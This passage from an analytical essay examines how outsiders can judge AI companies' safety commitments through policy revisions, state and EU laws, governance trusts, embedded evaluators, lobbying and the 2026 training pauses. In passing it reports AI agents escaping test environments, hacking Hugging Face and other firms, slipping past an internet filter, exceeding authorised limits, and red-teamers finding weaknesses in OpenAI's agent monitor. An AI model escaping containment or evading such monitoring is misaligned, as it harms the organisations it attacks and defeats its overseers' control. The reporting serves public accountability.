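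Many outsiders were unpersuaded. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments worthless. The strongest reply to Karnofsky came from a critic in the comments on his post, who wrote, "That's not how commitments work." The critic argued that the old policy never really said when Anthropic would pause, because the condition that mattered was whether its leaders still thought pausing was a good idea. If they didn't, they could change the policy.

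The same critic said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses had himself tied there so he could not follow the sirens. Karnofsky replied that his own writing had always allowed for exceptions. In his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, for example, he suggested that companies could include an escape clause in case a less careful rival was close to building a more capable model. He also wrote that he wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

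Anthropic could have kept the pledge and used its existing escape clause if necessary. It would then have had to announce that a specific danger existed and that it was going ahead anyway. Karnofsky considered a similar option, keeping the new policy in reserve until the company had to invoke the clause. He said this would not obviously have been wrong, but he leaned against it, partly because staff needed to know whether to work on achievable improvements or on whatever would make the risk very low.

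The pressure on staff is a good reason to change the old arrangement, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had to drop the pause. The company could have asked an outside body to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. That would not have addressed Karnofsky's other objection, that pausing alone could be a mistake even if the model was dangerous. He expects that in the present political climate a lone pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its rivals. Some of his critics think that political support for a pause depends partly on what leading companies say and do. No frontier company has tested either prediction by stopping for years.

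Anthropic replaced its most demanding promise before any model had clearly triggered it, which shows that a company can drop a safety commitment without ever violating it. For predicting a company's behaviour, this matters more than who is right about pausing. Anthropic made the change openly and explained its reasons at length, but people who had relied on the promise, perhaps when deciding where to work, lost that assurance. Karnofsky said he had seen few specific examples of people who had made important plans based on the promise.

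### Promises that depend on rivals

Other companies have also tied their safeguards to what competitors do. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce any adjustment. It also promised that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

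Outsiders can see when a rival releases a system that might trigger OpenAI's clause, and whether OpenAI announces an adjustment as promised. But OpenAI decides whether the rival's system is high-risk and whether its safeguards are comparable, and it has a commercial interest in the answers.

Stelling and colleagues found related provisions in Meta's and Google DeepMind's policies. Meta's most serious threshold applied only if its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so the model could fall below that threshold if a rival's model was equally dangerous. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version let the company consider how much risk a model would add to the risk competitors had already created.

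These provisions can lower standards across an industry even if every company follows its own policy. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each allows itself to pose 10% more risk than its rival's last model. After eight releases, the risk will have more than doubled. The provisions do have a reasonable purpose, because a company that stops while a less careful rival continues may lose business without making anybody safer. An observer should look for a limit the company will not cross, whatever its competitors do.

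### Promises outside the frameworks

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, over the next four years. The promise was less precise than it sounded, because OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had or a schedule for providing it to the researchers. The promised amount would also become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company grew. If its computing power tripled every year, 20% of what it had in mid-2023 would be less than 1% of what it had three years later.

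Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the research team, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests. Outsiders learned about this from people who had worked there. Comparing versions of a document would not have revealed it, because the problem was how the company allocated its computers.

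Google's removal of its weapons pledge in February 2025 is much easier to see in the text. The 2018 principles listed applications that the company would not pursue, and the new version had no such list. Google instead promised appropriate human oversight and due diligence, and said it would respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Anyone who learned of a contract to build a weapon could have called it a breach of the 2018 version, but would now have to show that Google had supervised the work badly or ignored the principles of international law and human rights.

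### How to read a revision

These cases suggest five things to compare when a company revises its policy. Each sign of weakening also has a possible innocent explanation.

| What to compare | Sign of weakening | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs | "Will" becomes "may" | Lawyers became more cautious because a regulator can now enforce the text |
| Thresholds and scope | A number disappears, or the rule covers fewer dangers | The old measure did not track the real danger |
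| Decision-makers | A named body becomes an unnamed one, or executives take over from the board | The company has reorganised |
| Timing | The change removes a duty just before a launch would have triggered it | Preparing for the launch exposed a flaw in the rule |
| Published reasons | There are none, or they were equally available when the company made the promise | The company cannot explain without revealing security details |

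It is more useful to work out what the old text would have required the company to do over the next few months, and whether the new text still requires it, than to count these signs. A count would be misleading because a company might change twenty verbs in a section that never affects its decisions.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy is a good test of the method because it changed only one rule. The company's ASL-3 security standard was meant to protect the weights of models that might help people make weapons. The standard already did not cover threats from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee secretly working for a capable foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2 extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and to any insider working for a state.

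The revision narrowed the scope of the safeguards, so Anthropic could now meet its standard without being able to stop a skilled employee from stealing a model. The change log lists no change to the verbs or decision-makers. The capability threshold also stayed the same, so a reader who checked only when the safeguards applied would have missed the revision.

The revision took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated the standard. The timing is suspicious, but staff would have had to check every line of the standard before the launch, and they could have found a real mistake in it. If a company releases a major model every three months, a revision has about a 9% chance of falling in the eight days before a release, but only if revisions are made at random times, which they aren't.

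Anthropic published its reasons. It was mainly worried about large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, and thought a trick that defeats the model's safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that only a few employees might be capable of stealing the weights. This is plausible, but a single thief could give large numbers of people access by publishing the weights online. The argument therefore depends on such a theft being very unlikely, and the change log gives no estimate of how likely it is. The explanation doesn't seem to rely on anything that happened in the six weeks since the previous version.

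Karnofsky later recalled that people at Anthropic had understood the ASL-3 security goal in different ways. One interpretation was achievable but not very ambitious, and he thought a more ambitious one was not reasonably achievable. He was not discussing this revision specifically, but his account makes it more likely that Anthropic narrowed the standard partly because it could not meet a stricter one in time.

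Version 2.2's change to a single footnote probably weakened Anthropic's security rules in a way that made a launch easier, but the weakening was limited and the company disclosed it. The change should have made an observer less confident that the rules would delay a release, and somewhat more confident that Anthropic would announce changes to them. Both predictions held nine months later, when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge before having to act on it and published its reasons. An observer could have made both predictions in May 2025, though this is only one success and it is easier to see in hindsight.

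## Laws, trustees and embedded evaluators that bind AI companies

Anthropic could drop its pause pledge in February 2026 because nobody outside the company had the power to stop it. Outsiders now have some power over AI companies through laws, trustees and a charity that can choose directors, and evaluators who work inside the companies' offices. Each of these arrangements binds a company only while it lasts, so an observer needs to know who could end it, how quickly, what they would lose by doing so, and whether anyone would notice.

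### Laws that enforce a company's own policy

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made frontier safety frameworks compulsory for the largest developers, which must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" them, according to the California Legislature's digest of the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) puts the cut-off at $500 million in annual revenue. The frameworks must cover models used only inside the company as well as those it releases (DLA Piper, 2025).

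California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework, or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about the catastrophic risks of its models or how it manages them. A false or misleading statement is not a violation if it was reasonable and made in good faith.

But each company writes its own framework, so it largely decides what it can be fined for. If a framework promises an outside audit before every release, releasing a model without one would break the law. The company could lawfully release the same model if it deleted the promise beforehand and published its reasons. Nobody has to approve the change or find the reasons convincing. DLA Piper notes that a company has 30 days to publish a "material modification" and a justification for it, and that the law doesn't define the term.

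SB 53 therefore lets companies change a promise easily, but makes it harder to do so quietly. If it had applied in September 2025, Google DeepMind might have had to explain why it stopped naming the councils that oversee its decisions. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because vague wording is hard to violate. A specific promise in an SB 53 framework is better evidence of intent than the same promise in a blog post, because the company has accepted a legal risk it could have avoided by being vague.

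In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, to satisfy SB 53. It said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and might differ from what the law required. Two months later, Anthropic removed the pause pledge from the voluntary policy. SB 53's rule on modifications would have applied to that change only if the pledge was also part of the compliance framework.

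A company has a reasonable case for keeping a voluntary document separate from the binding one, because it can set ambitious goals more freely if missing them isn't an offence. But it can also put its most demanding promises where nobody can enforce them. Observers should therefore give less weight to any promise that appears only in the voluntary document. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies wherever a company makes them, including in the voluntary document.

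An early dispute over SB 53 concerned the wording of OpenAI's framework. In February 2026, Fortune reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, about OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for hacking, and the group said the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to instructions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. If a company can settle such a dispute by explaining what it meant, the law adds little to the company's own judgement.

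The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company could not have escaped that ban by editing its own policy. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act much closer to SB 53, though with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

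The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on AI companies regardless of their own policies. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Meta refused to sign it but is still bound by the act. Companies that signed must give the EU's AI Office their frameworks and any updates. Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts this disclosure to regulators with California's public reports. European officials may therefore notice that a company has weakened a rule when the public can't see the change.

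| Law | What the company must follow | Who enforces it | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Mostly a framework it wrote itself | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Mostly a framework it wrote itself | New York's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Duties set out in the act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

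For a company with revenue of $10 billion a year, a $1 million penalty is about 53 minutes of revenue and a 3% penalty is 11 days. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in Europe, which could cost the company far more. It gained these powers over general-purpose models only in August 2026, so they have had little time to affect what companies do.

A company can't repeal any of these laws itself. California's legislature would have to pass another law, and the EU's Parliament and member governments would have to agree, so either change would take at least months and attract attention. The quickest way to undo the two state laws is through Congress, which can override both at once. AI companies' requests to Congress are therefore part of the evidence about their commitments.

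### Suing over a promise

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an attack in July, when its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also claims that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping while assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

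Bonta's suit relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which apply whether or not a company put a promise in its SB 53 framework. If he wins, even a reassuring blog post could carry legal risk. Companies might respond by checking that their statements are true, or by making fewer of them.

The size of that risk depends on how a court counts violations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it counted a violation for every Californian who read a misleading statement, the penalties could reach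 billions. Bonta also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and take any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could matter more than the penalties.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company has published technical reports on the attack and says it has strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations, so the suit is better evidence about California's willingness to enforce than about OpenAI's honesty.

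California's financial dependence on the industry gave reason to doubt that willingness, but Bonta sued within about four months of the attack. Companies in the state attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta had prepared for such cases. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes his plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

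### Who can replace the directors

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, but they hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of its directors. Anthropic designed this right to grow until the trustees could choose a majority of the board. Since the board can replace the chief executive, the trustees could in principle use that majority to remove a leader or to protect a safety commitment when the leader changes.

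Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. How well the trust is protected therefore depends on how large that supermajority must be and who holds the votes. Suppose a change required 80% of all votes, and founders and employees held 25%. Outside investors couldn't weaken the trust unless some of these insiders agreed. If the insiders sold shares to outside investors until they held only 15%, the investors could weaken the trust without them.

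Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 should make such a change easier to notice. A listed American company must disclose who holds large blocks of its votes and generally must report a change to its charter within four business days. Investors can also sue over a false statement in a share prospectus, so its description of the trust is better evidence than the one on the company's website. But the listing brings in shareholders who may see the trust as an obstacle to profit.

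Anthropic's trust has appointed directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. These appointments don't show what would happen if the trustees wanted a director whom management opposed. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge while the trust existed, so the trustees either accepted the change or couldn't prevent it.

The trust's right to elect directors is also more secure than some of its newer powers. For example, Anthropic could take away the trust's right to demand outside reviews by revising the Responsible Scaling Policy, without a shareholder vote.

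OpenAI's structure also gives the attorneys general of Delaware and California a role, because the company began as a charity and later raised money through a business that the charity controlled. Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?* recounts that when OpenAI wanted to reorganise that business in 2025, the two attorneys general told its board that the plan "is subject to review". They allowed the reorganisation that October after OpenAI gave undertakings about safety and control.

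The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove directors of the company that builds the models. The Foundation's safety committee can order the company to hold back a release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not the financial interests of its shareholders. OpenAI also agreed to tell the attorneys general before making major changes to these arrangements.

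OpenAI can't undo these commitments just by editing a web page, and officials with legal powers would have warning if it tried. But the attorneys general had the most influence while OpenAI still needed them to approve its reorganisation. To enforce the commitments now, they would probably have to go to court and prove a breach. Most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the outset, so they were largely supervising themselves.

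The safety committee is valuable mainly if it will stop a release that management wants. A delay that management chose is weak evidence that the committee would do so, even if the committee approved the delay. Bonta is suing the Foundation as well as the company, which may mean he thinks the Foundation failed to supervise, though lawyers routinely sue a parent organisation together with the business it controls.

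### Evaluators inside the companies

Directors and regulators can act only on what they know, and most of the relevant evidence is inside the companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can question those redactions in public without revealing what was removed.

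Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture remain off limits. Many employees at a large AI company presumably can't see all of those things either, so this is a smaller departure from the promise than it may seem. The architecture is the most serious omission because it might affect what a model can do. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

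Earlier that week Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with the talks later said Anthropic had recently become more open. Bad publicity may therefore have influenced the final terms, but a company that gives way under pressure can still be bound by what it signs.

METR has since published one substantial investigation of Anthropic. It began before the promise, and Anthropic says it is separate from the embedded scheme. For about 11 weeks from mid-August, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. On 5 November it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as three times.

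Anthropic gave METR extensive access. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list, which includes test scores for unreleased models, computing figures, internal surveys and about 15 staff interviews. Two of Anthropic's leading researchers on the subject also met METR frequently. But METR's "pipeline of information was relatively narrow", in words quoted by The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and Anthropic refused a few of its requests for data.

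METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative from the version that outside readers saw. METR could say that material was missing and whether its conclusions depended on it, but it had no other remedy. It acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the officer responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. Not wanting to speed up rivals is a plausible safety reason, but commercial interest would have led Anthropic to remove much of the same material, so outsiders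 can't tell the two motives apart. A regulator that could read the full report under a duty of confidentiality could at least check whether the redactions were justified.

The study still produced a finding that Anthropic had reason to dislike, which was that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic let METR publish this finding weeks before its shares went on sale. The headline figure is weak evidence of candour, because some investors may have welcomed news of faster progress. The criticism of the risk report is stronger evidence, because a misleading report gives investors no reason to buy shares.

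The finding also bears on Anthropic's own rules. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not describing an official METR decision, said Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its scaling policy. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood. Anthropic still makes the decision about a threshold, but if an informed outsider disagrees, readers can compare their reasons. They couldn't do that when only the company had seen the data.

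METR's earlier work suggests that outside review can change what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) released two versions of its review of an Anthropic risk report, and the second took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. Small investigations can also find real problems. METR (2026) reports that in October, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses.

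### What OpenAI delivered

On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The parties must have been negotiating before the suit, so the suit can't be the only reason OpenAI signed. The table compares these agreements to METR's two arrangements at Anthropic.

| | METR's study of Anthropic's progress | METR's embedded team at Anthropic | OpenAI's first agreements |
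|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Much the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, data and staff for each agreed topic |
| **Main limits** | Some sensitive topics and data | Customer data, privileged material and architecture | Short pilots, no access to Slack, and limits on whom evaluators can talk to |
| **Redactions** | Anthropic could remove anything | Narrowly defined, and METR can challenge them | Under Apollo's terms, confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

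In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the work but thinks it falls well short of Altman's promise. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than METR had proposed. None of the four evaluators is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is what observers of its commitments would most like to know.

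Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but an employee who knows about a broken promise may have no document to prove it.

Three safety researchers, recently dismissed by OpenAI, criticised the terms. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why outside auditors were bargaining over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. He said nobody had a good answer. The three may resent the company, but they had worked closely with METR, and the published terms support their main point.

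OpenAI calls this a first phase and says it intends a broader assessment by Transluce early in 2027. Altman set no date, so it is too early to call the promise broken. But if the later agreements are also narrow and temporary, the pilots will look more like a replacement for the promise than a first step toward keeping it.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under September's White House accord, where it had "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls". Zvi noticed that the statement did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. Four short assessments plausibly meet the accord's standard but fall short of employee-like access. A newer, weaker promise can help a company retreat from an older one without admitting it.

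Nobody can enforce the accord, so a company could ignore it at once without legal penalty. Outsiders would have trouble noticing because the accord leaves so much to internal controls. OpenAI had promised to admit evaluators more than two weeks before the signing, so the accord deserves little credit for the idea, though it may have helped people within OpenAI argue for it.

The evaluators' own position is fragile because the companies that choose them can also decide not to invite them back. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but it needs them to give it access. According to a reader's comment on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR acknowledged in a footnote that the companies in that pilot could leave silently and that it had held back some unflattering claims to preserve its relationships with them.

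The embedded team would be harder to remove quietly because Anthropic has announced its size and terms. A law could make removal harder still by requiring companies to admit evaluators and letting someone else choose them. The announced schemes give no outside group a known way to force a company to keep the access open, whereas the Bangladesh factory agreement let unions take a brand to arbitration.

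### What a company asks lawmakers for

A company's private requests to legislators are useful evidence because legislators could pass laws that bind it. In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill on AI safety. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require large developers to test models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents and undergo regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

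These duties would make several voluntary practices legally required, and a company that wanted no restraint would be unlikely to propose them. The provisions on stopping a model are much weaker. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek a block, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington.

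Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government would have to tolerate disasters below the bill's threshold. That threshold consists of the same two figures that SB 53 uses to define the catastrophic risks a company's framework must address. But a threshold that suits deciding which risks a company must write about may be too high for deciding when a government can intervene.

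The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic publicly supported SB 53 in 2025. In June 2026 it wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft is consistent with that statement only if the draft itself would be a strong federal law.

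Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's leaked draft bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading companies had offered, but he thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of Representatives. In comments quoted in Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said the draft gave the government almost no power to write new rules and less power than the FRONTIER Act to shut a model down in an emergency, though it had better provisions on auditors' access to information. Zvi was harsher and thought Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of safety by offering to override important state laws in exchange for little enforcement.

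Bullock suggested another reason for weakening the emergency powers, which is that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse them. Anthropic had grounds for that fear, since the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. A company that fears abuse might therefore write the same clause as one that fears any enforcement. But if an alternative gave strong powers to an independent agency, with prompt review by a court, the company that fears abuse could support it, while the other would probably look for another objection.

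Anthropic first responded that the bill represented proposals it had been advocating publicly since June. Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a fuller answer from Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the proposals as a bill, that the draft did not include everything Anthropic would like to see become law, and that some of Amodei's newer ideas about slowing AI development were not ready to become legislation. He agreed that the draft needed improvement and said Anthropic would revise it to make clearer that states kept an important role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a company's ability to shut down a model.

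Anthropic started with a bill weaker in important respects than one already under discussion. Since negotiators usually start by asking for more than they expect to get, this is some evidence that Anthropic did not regard stronger enforcement as a priority. But it may have wanted more and asked only for what it thought a divided Congress would pass.

A company's lobbying spending is much less informative. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but a company seeking stricter rules has to pay lobbyists too. Political donations are easier to interpret when the recipient has a clear aim. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that in 2025 chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, as its first target. Brockman gave the money personally, so the donation is better evidence of how one powerful executive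 might treat a safety law than of the company's official position.

Cimino's promised revision is a more direct test of Anthropic. His explanation will look more credible if the next draft protects the state powers he named. If Anthropic changes the wording but the bill would still override the same laws, its private position will be the same as before the leak.

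## The pauses and refusals of 2026, seen from outside

A company's requests to lawmakers show which rules it could accept, but observers can also learn from a pause what the company will give up before any rule applies. There were several pauses to compare in 2026, though nearly everything outsiders know about them comes from the companies that made them. Observers therefore have to ask what triggered each pause, what it exempted, what conditions had to be met before it ended, and who decided that.

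### OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, according to the list of incidents in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 7 August it paused internal work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, wherever that work did not meet its tightened controls. On 18 August it said it had also paused, for two weeks, the "deployment-focused" reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

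The two-week halt was narrower than the phrase "training pause" suggests, because by OpenAI's description it would not have covered pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. OpenAI also decided for itself when the large run was safe to start, and it began releasing Astra to selected customers six days after that run began. There was no earlier public launch date, so outsiders can't tell whether the halt delayed Astra by weeks or not at all.

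The companies faced pressure from a staff letter as well as the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the summer pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic as a direct result of the letter, which both companies had endorsed within hours of its publication. Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, welcomed the pauses but added, "Next time let's do it proactively". Pausing after a company's own agents have attacked someone is weaker evidence of a lasting commitment than pausing beforehand, because even a company acting tactically would want to be seen responding.

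OpenAI's judgement that it was safe to resume did not hold up for long. On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had announced a pause of "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to a different problem, agents' probing of American government websites during the summer.

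This sequence suggests a flawed exit test more than bad faith. OpenAI had strong reason to avoid a second embarrassment but missed a way out that an agent found within weeks. An outside assessor might have missed it too, but would not have had a launch that depended on the result.

The wording of the September pause is also ambiguous. "With tool-use" could apply to everything in the list or only to inference, which means running a finished model. On the first reading, OpenAI could have continued any training that didn't give the model tools. Journalists generally reported a pause in training its latest models, which is closer to the second reading.

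OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, a condition only OpenAI could judge. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that by 30 November the company was describing the pause as something it had already done, at a "real competitive cost". Press accounts of that statement give no date for a restart. METR's November agreement to examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning doesn't settle whether training has resumed, because that run could predate the pause. Outsiders can't check the claimed competitive cost without knowing how long the pause lasted.

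### The model OpenAI held back

At the end of September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns, and that the company spoke of balancing the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

A withheld release is easier to check than a training pause, because anyone can see whether the model is on sale. OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 late, when it had paid for most of the training and could expect income within weeks. But a tactical company might have made the same decision, because after Hugging Face, selling a model known to exceed its instructions would have invited lawsuits. OpenAI could also release a successor that shares most of GPT-6.1's training under another name, so whether the next model passes the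 test that GPT-6.1 failed matters more than whether GPT-6.1 is ever released.

Other companies had similar incidents and reacted differently. Google disclosed in September, and only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. Meta's Muse model broke into another company in the summer. In September Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. An incident doesn't force a company to stop work and announce it, so OpenAI's pauses are some evidence about OpenAI itself.

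### Anthropic's summer halt

On 30 July Anthropic said that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests. The company had discovered this by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. On 31 August it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused reinforcement learning in its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It later lifted some of these restrictions. Anthropic decided when each kind of work could resume, although Fortune reports that it asked METR to review the incidents.

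Stopping an activity is not always a sign of caution. Halting the evaluations removed an immediate danger, since a misconfigured test had let the models reach the internet. But companies also use evaluations to find out what their models can do, so a long halt would leave everyone knowing less about the models while sales continued. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after it described the halt.

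Anthropic's share prospectus later gave more detail about its models' escapes. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, four models had reached real computer systems from their test environments, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One found a stored password, gained administrator access to an outside system and obtained an individual's personal data. The newspaper reported that Anthropic had not previously disclosed these incidents. If so, securities law led the company to disclose facts it had left out of its voluntary posts.

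### Two essays and a prospectus

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", partly because of how fast AI had advanced since roughly the summer. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* summarises his proposals as embedded evaluators, common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first, and Amodei presented slowing down as something for the industry to do together.

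In the prospectus that followed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft, and that such delays could hold back revenue and let competitors get ahead. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) gives the same account.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing. Three of those actions restrain the company's own work.

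| | Delay to pretraining | Hold on general release | Wait before research use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What stops** | Pretraining of the next model, from November to January | General release of new frontier models | Using a newly trained model to help build its successor |
| **What continues** | Sales of current models | Sales of current models | Research with older models |
| **When it ends** | When security and alignment are good enough | When the misuse classifiers are good enough | After 14 days |
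| **Who decides** | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, though a fixed period leaves less to judge |

The hold on release has a precedent from April, when Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because of its skill at hacking and gave it to selected organisations to help them find flaws in their software. Such a hold protects the public from misuse but does not slow research, since the company can keep using the model internally. Elon Musk made a similar distinction in September, saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

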